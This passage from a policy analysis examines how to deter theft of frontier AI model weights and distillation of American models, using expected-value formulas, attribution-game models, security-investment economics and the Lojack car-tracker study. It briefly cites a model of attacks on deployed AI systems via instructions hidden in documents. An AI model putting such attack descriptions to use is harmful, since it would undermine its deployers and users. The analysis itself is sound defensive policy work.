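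There is also no sign that the government has punished anyone for distillation. By mid-October, it had put no company on the Entity List for it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies on November 23, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but those additions appear to have been about chips. One of the companies, Megaspeed, had faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips.

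*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. That was five weeks before Bessent said that listings would be an option. Chinese officials presumably know about the delay, which probably makes the threat less believable.

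Z.AI is a slightly different case, because the Commerce Department had already listed it in January 2025, under its other name, Zhipu, for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The September advisory says that it was distilling American models in 2026 anyway. Since Z.AI is already listed, the government can't use listing as a threat against it.

Exposure alone clearly didn't end distillation, but it is harder to say whether the practice has declined. The September advisory says Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 in June 2026, four months after publicly accusing Moonshot, so if the advisory is right, Moonshot must have continued after the accusation. The Business Times also reports a more recent count by Anthropic of nearly 200 million exchanges, about twelve times the February figure. The two counts may cover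 different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, so they don't establish growth anywhere near that large, but they also give no reason to think distillation shrank.

Better defences may have achieved more than the threats. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which was due in November. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects the safeguards to slow the smaller releases between flagship models, because those depend more on further training with other models' answers, while the chip rules will mostly affect the large training runs.

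The November chip rule may therefore hurt Chinese developers badly without deterring them from distillation, because it restricts companies headquartered in China whether or not they do it. If anything, a developer with less computing power has more reason to learn from somebody else's model.

### Why distillation is only a partial guide

Distillation is a good test of whether a government will punish somebody it has already identified. It provides almost no evidence about whether investigators could detect or trace a theft of weights, because the provider's logs record every question a distiller asks, and the companies responsible sell their models under their own names.

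Tracing might not be the main limit on the chance of punishment. The estimated chance of tracing a theft was about 0.80 for a thief who uses the model openly and 0.16 for one who hides it. If the victim's government acted on only one in ten of the cases it solved, the chance of punishment would be 0.08 for the open thief and 0.016 for the hidden one. Even a perfect lineage test could not raise either figure above 0.10.

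There are also decent reasons to expect a firmer response to weight theft than to distillation. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime, while distillation is common around the world and often legal. American developers are poorly placed to complain about distillation, because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, sometimes perhaps unlawfully. Stolen weights are worth more than a collection of model outputs, and the government would find it harder to justify ignoring their theft. The record on distillation therefore probably understates how often the United States would respond to weight theft, although the June decision suggests that trade talks could still prevent a response.

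Punishment is also less useful against weight theft than against distillation. A distiller has to keep collecting answers from the model, so a government can offer to lift sanctions if the company stops, and the provider's logs will help show whether it has. A thief that has copied the weights needs nothing more from the provider. It could promise to delete the file, but nobody could check that no other copy exists. The most a government could usefully demand is that companies stop selling the model or using it in public.

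### Announcing the penalty in advance

The main argument for stating penalties in advance is that a threat can't deter anyone who hasn't heard it. No state has yet seen what happens to a weight thief, and most have seen American officials describe distillation in alarming terms and then do very little. A published rule would give them some idea of what to expect. It would also make backing down more embarrassing for the United States, and it could let allies agree on their part in a response before anyone has to act on a particular accusation.

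Ambiguous threats also have advantages. A thief who knows the precise rule can stop just short of breaking it. If the government threatened sanctions only for stealing a complete set of weights, a state might settle for a compressed copy. A detailed rule could also reveal what investigators can detect. A government that announces a severe penalty and then doesn't impose it looks weaker than one that announced nothing.

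In its discussion of H.R. 8283, Just Security defends a middle course that lets the president impose sanctions without requiring them. It argues that the president could then delay sanctions, make them depend on what the other side does, or trade them for something in negotiations, none of which would be possible if sanctions were automatic. This is right about bargaining with a known offender but less convincing about deterrence, because the thief also knows that the president can trade the penalty away. On average, a $10 billion penalty that the thief thinks has a one in ten chance of being imposed deters no more than a certain penalty of $1 billion.

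The best compromise is probably to promise a modest penalty firmly and leave the rest vague. The United States could announce that any company caught running a model built from stolen weights will go on the Entity List, regardless of who stole them, and that it reserves the right to do much more. The company might not care much, but the government could plausibly carry out the threat every time. The threat would also work against thieves who want to sell the model, who are the easiest to trace.

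This would not deter a state that wants the weights for its own spies. The threat has to be a penalty that its leaders care about, such as tariffs or the loss of access to chips. Governments find these penalties the hardest to impose when they can't show anyone their evidence.

### Whether denial could do the job alone

The usual argument against relying on security alone, even though penalties are rare, is that an attacker who faces no penalty for failing will keep trying. If each attempt on a developer's weights had a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, a state that tried 20 times, which isn't many for an intelligence service, would have a 64% chance of getting them at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, because a developer that catches an intruder fixes the hole.

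Just Security makes the same case about distillation, arguing that defences only contain the problem because the companies responsible still gain a lot and lose almost nothing. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that this underrates defence, since the safeguards seem to have had some effect while the government was still deciding what to do. But the companies evidently kept trying, and the providers have to stay ahead of them indefinitely.

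Punishing failed attempts can help, as well as punishing successful ones. A foiled break-in still leaves logs, and investigators don't need to find a matching model to work out who was responsible. The government could also act while the weights were still safe, when a penalty might prevent a theft. A state that expected to be punished for every attempt it was caught making might try twice instead of twenty times. If each attempt had the same 5% chance of success, that would cut its chance of succeeding at least once from 64% to just under 10%.

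## Calculating when theft stops being worthwhile

A state that is thinking of stealing model weights would compare what it stands to gain with what the attempt and any punishment might cost. A rough version of that comparison needs five quantities:

- V is what the weights are worth to the thief.
- C is what an attempt costs, whether or not it succeeds.
- S is the penalty.
- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
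- q is the chance that, after a successful theft, the victim's government traces the thief and imposes the penalty.

### The basic condition

The thief pays C for certain. With probability p it gets the weights, worth V, and then faces a chance q of paying S. Its average gain from an attempt is

p(V − qS) − C

If the thief cares only about its average gain, it stays away when this figure is negative, which happens when

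p < C ÷ (V − qS)

This assumes that V is larger than qS. If it isn't, the expected penalty is at least as large as the prize, and an attempt isn't worthwhile even if it is sure to succeed.

Dividing the condition by p instead puts it in terms of C ÷ p, the average amount a thief spends per success if it keeps trying at the same odds. At a 5% chance of success and $0.5 billion an attempt, a success takes 20 attempts and $10 billion on average. Even a persistent state should give up if the attempts cost more in total than the weights are worth to it, after allowing for the penalty.

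This example uses V = 10, C = 0.5 and S = 10, in billions of dollars. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. C is half the budget that the draft SL5 standard assumes for its attacker. The values of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.80 for q come from the earlier estimates of how often investigators could trace a theft.

| q | Situation | The thief stays away if p is below |
|---|---|---|
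| 0 | No forensics, or no penalty | 5% |
| 0.16 | The thief hides the model | 6% |
| 0.30 | The thief hides it, but logs and spies also provide evidence | 7% |
| 0.80 | The thief uses the model openly | 25% |
| 0.95 | Almost certain punishment | 100% |

Going from no forensics to a q of 0.30 raises the limit by only about two percentage points, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it by 75 points. Increasing the expected penalty has the most effect when it already offsets nearly all of the prize. Against a thief who hides, the government would need a penalty of $62.5 billion to offset the prize entirely ($10 billion ÷ 0.16).

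The limit is also proportional to C, the cost of an attempt, so doubling that cost deters theft as much as halving the chance of success. If AI agents made break-ins ten times cheaper, the limit for the thief who hides would drop from 6% to 0.6%.

The 25% figure is too high for a thief who can choose between using the model openly and hiding it. Suppose hiding the model means giving up some sales, so the weights are worth 7 instead of 10. After the expected penalty, the hidden model is worth 7 − 1.6 = 5.4, while the open one is worth only 10 − 8 = 2. The thief would hide it, and would be deterred only if p were below 0.5 ÷ 5.4, or about 9%. Good forensics would still help, mainly by making the thief forgo the sales. But a state that wants the model for its own hackers gives up nothing by hiding it, so p would still have to be below 6% to deter it.

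### Punishing attempts that fail

The basic condition leaves out penalties for failed attempts. Let f be the chance that the government traces and punishes a failed attempt, and F the penalty for it. The thief's average gain becomes

p(V − qS) − (1 − p)fF − C

and it stays away when

p < (C + fF) ÷ (V − qS + fF)

If the government traces and punishes a quarter of failed attempts with a $2 billion penalty, fF is 0.5, and the limit for the thief who hides rises from 6% to about 11%. To get the same effect from forensics after successful thefts, the government would have to raise q from 0.16 to about 0.55.

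A modest penalty can be enough to deter theft because most attempts fail. At a 10% chance of success, a thief fails an average of nine times for each theft it completes, and it risks the penalty each time.

Punishing failed attempts is difficult because states probe foreign companies all the time. A foiled intruder may have been after emails, so the government would have to show that the intruder was after the weights. The United States also spies on other countries and might not want them to start punishing every attempt they catch.

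### When the thief tries anyway

Prevention still helps when it fails to deter a thief, but forensics mostly doesn't. Suppose p is 10% and q is 0.16, which puts the limit at 6%, so the thief goes ahead. If the developer improves its security until p is 7%, the thief still goes ahead, but the chance of losing the weights falls by almost a third. If the government instead raises q to 0.30, the limit rises to 7%, so the thief still goes ahead and the chance of losing the weights stays at 10%. The government would have to raise q to 0.5 to deter this thief.

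An investigation after a theft may show how the thief got in, so that the developer can fix the hole before the next attempt. It can also alert the government to what the thief can now do, but the thief still has the weights.

The same asymmetry appears in simulations of one state's cyberattack on another's critical infrastructure. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) compares five measures across 1,000 scenarios with varying costs and effects. Public warnings and offensive cyber operations, which relied heavily on the threat of punishment, were among the best measures in some scenarios and among the worst in others. They did nothing to limit the damage when they failed to dissuade the attacker. Banning or restricting the rival's technology was most often the best measure, because it could both discourage an attack and limit the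 harm.

The ranking is weak evidence because its inputs came from published literature and seven analysts, some of them junior, and because infrastructure can recover from an attack in a way that stolen weights can't. But the asymmetry doesn't depend on those estimates, because it results from a threat influencing an attacker before the attack.

### When there are several suspects

So far the calculation has involved one thief. In practice, several states might want the weights, and investigators may not be sure which one stole them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks in general. The model has three steps.

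1. Chance gives one of several potential attackers an opportunity, or gives nobody one. An attacker with an opportunity decides whether to take it.
2. The defender sees a noisy signal, which stands for everything investigators can find out, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. Some signals are more likely after an attack by one state than by another, but they may not settle the matter. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened.
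3. The defender estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

Attackers gain from attacking and lose if the defender punishes them. The defender gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one, so it punishes only when it is confident enough. In one worked example, it has to be more than 75% sure of guilt.

The signal can mislead the defender in three ways, each of which has a counterpart in weight theft.

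| Error | A real case | In weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: the defender sees an attack that didn't happen | In 2018, Democrats reported an apparent Russian attempt on their voter database. Hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch had staged it. | A lineage test matches an independently trained model, or investigators mistake distillation for theft. |
| Detection failure: the defender misses a real attack | Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by its own people when Stuxnet was breaking its centrifuges. | Someone copies the weights and runs them on isolated machines, and the developer never finds out. |
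| Misidentification: the defender blames the wrong attacker | In 1998, the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for break-ins by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. | Investigators blame a state that bought the weights from a criminal for the break-in itself. |

Detection failure and misidentification both directly lower q, the thief's chance of punishment. Misidentification also puts an innocent state at risk. False alarms weaken deterrence in a less obvious way. Baliga and colleagues show that a potential attacker cares about how much attacking raises its chance of punishment, so a penalty it would suffer anyway gives it no reason to hold back.

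In the terms used here, let q₀ be the chance that the government punishes a state that has stolen nothing. If a failed attempt leaves that chance unchanged, the condition becomes

p < C ÷ (V − (q − q₀)S)

When q is 0.80 and q₀ is 0.30, the limit is 10% instead of 25%. Broad export controls have the same weakness when a government imposes them on a country regardless of what that country steals.

### Why one state's aggression emboldens the others

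When one state attacks more often, every other state becomes a less likely suspect in any given theft. Suppose states A and B attempt thefts equally often. After one theft, investigators find a clue that is four times as likely to appear if B did it as if A did. They should be 80% sure that B did it (4 ÷ 5), and a government that needs 70% confidence would punish B.

Now suppose A starts attempting thefts four times as often. The same clue is now equally likely to have come from either state, so the investigators are only 50% sure that B is responsible, and the government does nothing. Although B hasn't changed its behaviour, it can now steal with less fear, so it will probably steal more. That makes A look a little less guilty when the clues point to A.

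This doesn't escalate without limit in the model, because suspicion depends on how much each state attacks relative to the others. If every state doubled its attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before and face just as much punishment.

A government that threatens only the most likely culprit makes it easier for others to steal. Wolitzky told MIT News, in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, that "focusing your attention on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake." For weight theft, the obvious suspect is China, since American agencies have accused six of its companies of distillation. Another state could route a theft through Chinese servers and expect many people to blame China.

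States have disguised their attacks as another state's before. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, an attacker choosing which state to imitate prefers one that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to recognise. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that AI could make such imitation easier, either because many attackers will use similar tools or because AI can copy another attacker's style. It also notes that AI might help investigators process more information.

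Faked evidence that another state carried out the break-in doesn't help a company that openly sells a model matching the stolen weights. The company can claim that it bought the weights, but it can't pass the model off as somebody else's. Blaming another state works best for a thief who also hides the model.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Four kinds of improvement always strengthen deterrence in the model, or at least never weaken it.

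- The defender detects attacks that it used to miss, and always identifies the right attacker. A clue that only one hacking group leaves would help in this way.
- The defender detects more attacks of every kind, while its ability to identify attackers stays the same. Better logging at developers might achieve this.
- The defender has fewer false alarms. Insisting on a near-perfect match between individual weights, instead of a similar pattern across layers, would reduce them.
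- The defender misses some attacks entirely instead of detecting them and suspecting the wrong party.

If thefts by criminals leave much the same traces as thefts by state B, then failing to notice the criminals' thefts would make the evidence against B clearer and the government readier to punish B. This helps explain how detecting more attacks can backfire. That is still a poor reason to stop looking for thefts by criminals, since a developer that notices one can fix the vulnerability that allowed it.

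In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest produce a signal that usually indicates an Israeli attack. A second signal comes only from Saudi attacks. Iran punishes whichever country the signal suggests. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%.

Iran then improves its detection so that it notices every Israeli attack, but the newly noticed ones produce the Saudi signal. The results follow step by step:

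1. When Iran sees the Saudi signal, it can now be only 38% sure that Saudi Arabia was responsible, instead of certain. It needs more than 75%, so it stops punishing Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity.
3. Some of those attacks produce the Israeli signal, so Iran's confidence in that signal falls from 76% to 62%, and it stops punishing Israel too.
4. Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity.

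Iran can now detect more, but it punishes nobody. A weight security programme could go wrong similarly if it uncovered many thefts by insiders and criminals whose traces resembled a state's. Collecting more evidence about who was responsible would reduce that risk.

The other kind of backfire comes from making strong evidence even stronger. In a second example, the United States sometimes sees what look like attacks from North Korean servers, though a quarter of the time this signal appears when nobody has attacked. North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of the signals. The Americans then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, they always retaliate. When they don't, the signal looks more like a false alarm, and they retaliate only a third of the time. North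 Korea responds by attacking a third of the time instead of a quarter.

A near-perfect test of whether one model was derived from another could lead officials and allies to expect matching weights as proof of theft. A case built on logs and intercepted messages may then look weak to them, even though a thief who hides the model leaves investigators no weights to compare. A government that understands how rarely hidden models surface shouldn't read much into the lack of a match, but allies may well ask for one anyway.

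The examples prove that such effects are possible, but not that they are common. The economists chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, and the real cases they cite are consistent with their account but don't test it. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, so an improvement they don't know about would neither embolden nor deter them.

### Which threats to make firm

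A defender in this model does better if it can commit in advance to when it will retaliate, and the best commitment is selective. In another example, a defender that can't commit retaliates half the time after either an ambiguous or a clear signal. With commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after a clear signal and never after an ambiguous one. Retaliating more often after clear signals makes attacks rarer, so a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms, and retaliating after them would more often hurt an innocent party.

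This supports announcing a penalty for any company caught running a model whose individual weights match the stolen ones, but gives much less support to promising to punish every suspected theft.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, by the same three economists, argues for aiming threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, not the most aggressive ones. In the weight-theft calculation, a state with a 7% chance of success and a limit of 6% is close to being deterred. A state that values the weights at $100 billion has a limit of about half a percent, and even a q of 0.80 hardly changes it. Each state the government deters also leaves one fewer suspect, which makes thefts by the others easier to attribute.

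In the model, adding a harsher penalty to the government's options always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. If the government is unsure who was responsible, it may choose the mild response where it would otherwise have used the strong one, and attackers know that. For weight theft, a public advisory is one such mild response. It is easy to issue and takes some pressure off the government to do more.

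These results assume that the defender would want to punish an attacker it had identified with certainty, which the American record on distillation gives some reason to doubt.

### Paying for two defences without deterring an attack

A defender can sensibly pay for both finding weaknesses and repairing break-ins and still face attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows this for attacks on AI systems in use, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document. In its Stackelberg game, the defender first commits to how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do and how much on repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for weaknesses.

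The two sides race to find the same weakness. If a is the attacker's effort, r is how productive that effort is, and m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, the attacker wins with probability

ra ÷ (ra + m)

If the attacker wins, it profits at a rate v until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1 ÷ μ on average, where μ is the repair rate. Each unit of effort costs the attacker c. It gives up entirely when

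m × μ ≥ vr ÷ c

In the main numerical example, the right-hand side is 4, and both m and μ start at 1. With no further spending, the attacker succeeds half the time, and the defender's expected loss is 4. Suppose each extra unit of m costs 1.5 and each extra unit of μ costs 2. The defender's best choice is then to raise m to about 1.09 and μ to about 1.63. The product mμ is about 1.8, which is less than 4, so the attacker keeps trying and succeeds a third of the time.

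The defender stops there because, according to the model's formulas, spending enough to stop the attacks would cost about 3.4, while the chosen mix costs about 3.0 in spending and remaining losses combined. Cheaper repair would shorten the break-ins but wouldn't change the one-in-three chance, as long as the defender kept investing in both prevention and repair.

The numbers are in arbitrary units and don't come from data on real attacks. The model also fits weight theft poorly, because a developer can't repair the theft of a file. The closest equivalent to μ is the rate at which newer AI models make the stolen copy less valuable, which security spending can't increase. Forensics can't substitute for repair because it works through a penalty, which the model doesn't include.

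Adding a penalty is fairly simple. If the thief expects to lose qS after a success, then the prize is v ÷ μ − qS, and it gives up when

m ≥ (v ÷ μ − qS) × r ÷ c

In the example, with μ fixed at 1, an expected penalty of 1 would reduce the m needed for deterrence from 4 to 3. The effects of prevention and forensics add together here, but the total may still be too small to deter theft. A government could pay for both guarded data centres and an attribution laboratory and still leave the thief expecting a net gain.

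### Where the assumptions fit badly

These calculations all treat the thief as a single decision-maker that weighs its average gains and losses, but a state consists of agencies with different interests. An intelligence service gets the credit for stealing a frontier model, while the penalty falls on exporters and technology companies. If the officials who decide feel only a tenth of the penalty, the limit for a thief who uses the model openly falls from 25% to about 5.4%, barely above the limit with no forensics.

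The thief must also know S, at least roughly, and it has no precedent to learn from. A government could announce a figure, but *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) shows why a rival might not believe it. If a government can't bind itself, one that cares little about an attack can gain by sending the same costly signals as one that cares a lot. The thief therefore can't tell from the announcement alone which kind of government it faces.

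There may be no announced policy for deterring theft. *AI Security Priorities* consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and other organisations, who ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems as the most important item on the agenda. The strategy was not among the ten most cost-effective items, probably because it is hard to carry out.

A second set of simulations by Vonk and colleagues shows how much depends on such knowledge. The attacker chose rationally, and the defender knew exactly how the attacker would choose. Few attacks took place, because the defender could pick the cheapest measure that would stop them. Real governments don't know a rival's V to within a factor of ten, and the rival might not know it either until it has used the model.

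The weights' value could also jump if a state believed its enemy was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. That state might value the weights at hundreds of billions of dollars and accept a poor average return to avoid falling behind. No plausible trade penalty would then outweigh the weights' value, and the defender could do little about any term in the calculation except p and C.

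## Whether forensics weakens or strengthens spending on prevention

The thief's calculation treated the chance of success, p, as fixed, but the developer can change p by spending more or less on security. Better forensics might lead a developer to cut its security budget if it expects fewer thieves to try, or to raise it if a theft that would once have stayed secret is now likely to come out. A cut could cancel some of the protection the government hoped to gain from forensics.

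### The developer's choice

Three quantities describe the developer's side of the problem:

- z is what it spends on security.
- a is the chance that somebody attempts a theft.
- l is the developer's own loss if the theft succeeds, including lost sales, legal costs and a damaged reputation.

The developer wants to make its expected total cost as small as possible:

z + a × l × p(z)

Here p(z) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after the developer has spent z. The developer should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. Since the chance of an attempt, a, and the loss, l, appear only as a product, halving either has the same effect on the budget.

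The loss l excludes harm to anyone other than the developer. If a stolen model helps a hostile army, the developer doesn't pay for the damage, which is why Nevo expects companies to underinvest in security.

For an example in billions of dollars, suppose that

p(z) = 0.9 × exp(−z ÷ 0.1)

With no spending, an attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and each extra $100 million cuts the chance by about 63%. The cheapest total then comes from spending

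z = 0.1 × ln(9 × a × l)

If a is 0.5 and l is 2, the developer spends 0.1 × ln 9, or about $220 million, and an attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The table also shows what happens if forensics only halves a, and if it both halves a and triples l by making thefts more likely to become public. The last two rows replace l with society's total loss, which is 10 in this example.

| Case | a | Loss counted | Spending | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall chance of theft |
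|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forensics | 0.5 | 2 | $220m | 10% | 5% |
| Fewer attempts | 0.25 | 2 | $150m | 20% | 5% |
| Fewer attempts and more exposure | 0.25 | 6 | $260m | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Best for society, no forensics | 0.5 | 10 | $380m | 2% | 1% |
| Best for society, fewer attempts | 0.25 | 10 | $310m | 4% | 1% |

Forensics that only reduces attempts leaves the chance of theft at 5%, because the developer cuts its spending on prevention just enough to cancel the improvement. The cancellation is exact only because of the formula for p(z), but it shows that fewer attempts need not mean fewer thefts. The government would have paid for forensics, and the benefit would be a $70 million saving for the developer.

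Some reduction in spending is sensible, though. When attempts halve, the best budget falls from $380 million to $310 million, even counting society's whole loss. But the developer spends about $160 million too little both before and after that drop in attempts. Exposure narrows the gap to about $50 million, because the developer then bears more of the loss that its weak security causes.

### The Gordon-Loeb model and its 37% ceiling

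The developer's calculation is a version of a well-known model from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In the model, a firm protecting information knows how likely an attack is, how likely the attack is to succeed without extra security (the information's vulnerability, v), and how much a breach would cost. Each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and no amount makes the information perfectly safe.

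They worked through two formulas for the chance that an attack succeeds:

v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1)

The constants α and β describe how much security a dollar buys. With either formula, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without the extra security. With the formula on the left and β = 1, the limit is 25%.

The exponential formula in the example has the same 37% ceiling, which takes only a few steps to show. Without spending, the developer's expected loss is 0.9 × a × l. Call this M, and let x stand for M ÷ 0.1. The best budget is 0.1 × ln x, so as a share of M it is

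ln x ÷ x

The fraction of its expected loss that the developer spends is largest when x is e, about 2.72, where it equals 1 ÷ e, or about 37%. In the example without forensics, M is $900 million and x is 9, so the developer spends about 24% of its expected loss.

The 37% ceiling applies only to certain formulas for how spending reduces risk. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found cases that meet all of the original conditions and justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Loosening one technical condition pushed the figure close to 100%, which happens when each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left. For example, if $800 million would eliminate an expected loss of $900 million, a company should spend it. Nobody has measured how spending reduces risk for frontier weights.

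The formula also determines how much of the benefit of fewer attempts the developer cancels by spending less on prevention. With Gordon and Loeb's formula on the left and β = 1, halving the attempts would still reduce the chance of theft by 29%.

Gordon and Loeb say their model doesn't cover national assets or catastrophic losses, because it assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes. The model is therefore better suited to describing a developer's budget than how much a country should want spent. A government worried about the worst case would want more spent than the $380 million in the example.

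Some security measures can also only be bought whole, while the model assumes that a company can always buy a little more. Suppose a developer with a 10% chance of losing its weights in an attempt could build an isolated facility for $300 million and cut the chance to 1%. At a × l = 1, the facility would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $90 million, so the developer wouldn't build it unless a × l were above about 3.3. Society loses $5 billion on average from a theft (0.5 × 10), so the facility would save it $450 million. Forensics wouldn't change the developer's decision in either case in the table, since it only lowers a × l to 0.5 or raises it to 1.5.

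They find that, with the formula on the right, information worth protecting at medium vulnerability may not be worth protecting at high vulnerability. In a case with an expected loss of $400,000 from a successful attack, the firm should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. A developer that thinks it cannot stop an intelligence service might reasonably, from its own point of view, ignore intelligence services and guard against criminals.

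Gordon and Loeb also assume that spending doesn't affect how often attackers try. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the model to attack probabilities that change. This could matter against a thief who gives up once the chance of success is low enough. The earlier estimate of that limit was about 6% for a thief who hides the model, and reaching it would cost the developer about $270 million. Spending $220 million and accepting a 5% chance of a $2 billion loss costs $320 million on average, so deterring the thief would be cheaper. If forensics raised the limit to 7%, deterrence would cost about $250 million. The developer would then spend less and still deter the thief, but only if it knew the thief's limit, which it almost certainly wouldn't.

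### Compensation and rescue

Fewer attempted thefts are a fairly harmless reason to spend less on prevention. A developer may also spend less because it expects the government to rescue it after a theft. This is the standard form of moral hazard, in which people take less care when somebody else bears part of the loss.

A government that traced a stolen model to a foreign company could ban the company's products, which would protect the developer's sales. It could conceivably also seize the company's assets and give the developer some of the money. If the developer expects such help to make up half its loss, l falls from 2 to 1. If forensics also halves the attempts, the developer would spend only about $80 million on prevention, and an attempt would succeed 40% of the time. The overall chance of theft would double from 5% to 10%, making theft more common than with no forensics at all.

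Direct compensation seems unlikely when the thief is a state, because governments rarely recover damages from each other for espionage. Protection from a competitor that uses the stolen model is more plausible, since adding a foreign company to the Entity List is relatively easy for the U.S. government. The government could reduce the moral hazard by reserving such help for developers that had met a security standard before the theft.

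Insurers face the same problem and try to solve it by charging careless customers more. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would base premiums on a customer's level of self-protection. That would be hard for frontier weights, because insurers have no record of thefts to price from.

Vaaler (2023) suggests in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could* that companies may be insuring against breaches or leaving the problem to law enforcement. He gives the ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, and JBS, a meat processor, as possible examples of companies relying on law enforcement. He offers this as one explanation for the notification laws' disappointing results but doesn't test it.

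### Exposure, liability and better records

Forensics could also raise the developer's own loss by making secret thefts public. Suppose a theft costs the developer $1 billion in lost business whether or not anyone hears about it, and another $10 billion if it becomes public. If d is the chance of that happening, the developer's expected loss from a theft is

l = 1 + 10 × d

With a one in ten chance of exposure, l is 2, and with an even chance it is 6, which is the increase in the table. If forensics also halves the attempts, the developer spends more only if l more than doubles, which here requires the chance of exposure to rise above 30%.

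Lineage tests seem well suited to exposing developers whose weights were stolen, because a match identifies the developer even if nobody can identify the thief. They would also help plaintiffs harmed by a dangerous model, who have to show where it came from. Without a test, the developer could say that the model was somebody else's. The tests work mainly for models that people outside the thief's control can examine.

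The developer also controls much of the evidence, including its logs and the reference copy of its weights. A company that fears exposure can keep logs for a shorter time, look less hard for intruders, or withhold its findings from outsiders. Vaaler describes how the American bank Capital One responded when a hacker took data on more than 100 million customers and applicants in 2019. The bank hired a law firm, which hired the technical investigators, so that legal privilege might keep their reports from regulators and insurers. Exposure may therefore increase spending on lawyers as well as on security.

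Records have a more straightforward benefit, because the logs that help an investigator trace a theft a year later also help a security team notice an intruder the same night. If better records let every $80 million of security spending do what $100 million did before, the developer in the example would spend about $190 million instead of $220 million, but the chance that an attempt succeeds would fall from 10% to 8%. Since security can improve while spending falls, a government that wants to know whether forensics has made developers careless should test their defences as well as count their spending.

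### What hidden car trackers did to theft

The best evidence that tracing can reduce attempted thefts comes from Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. Lojack resembles forensics more than prevention, because it doesn't stop a thief from driving away.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) compares theft rates in 57 large American cities between 1981 and 1994, controlling for factors such as unemployment and policing. It relies on Lojack having reached cities at different times. Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had spread to 12 markets by the end of 1994.

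According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of an early version of the study, car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack arrived, and one fewer car was stolen each year for every three trackers in central cities. Other kinds of crime hardly changed, so a general fall in crime is less likely to explain the result. The police recovered 95% of the stolen cars that had trackers, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall, and arrested thieves three times as often.

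Very few cars had trackers, but thieves couldn't tell which ones did. *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides on the study, shows why this worried professional thieves. If 3% of cars have trackers, someone who steals 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one that has a tracker (1 − 0.97⁵⁰).

The owner of a car tracker got less than a tenth of its benefit, because it also deterred thieves from stealing other people's cars. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional tracker was worth as much as 15 times what it cost society, and far too few people bought one. Owners with theft insurance had even less reason to, since the insurer paid most of the loss. Developers probably have similarly weak reasons to pay for forensics, because a government that gets good at tracing stolen weights deters thieves from attacking any developer. This supports public funding for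 lineage tests and attribution.

The study's findings apply only partly to weight theft. If the chance of being caught is 3% per theft, a car thief who steals every week faces that risk repeatedly, but a state may need to steal weights only once. Car thieves also live where the police can arrest them, while a state's hackers may not. Trackers reduced victims' losses as well as the number of thefts because police could return stolen cars, whereas a thief can keep copies of stolen weights.

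The study also didn't measure whether drivers with trackers stopped locking their doors, which is the question that matters most here. It provides good evidence that tracing can lower theft but almost none about how owners respond.

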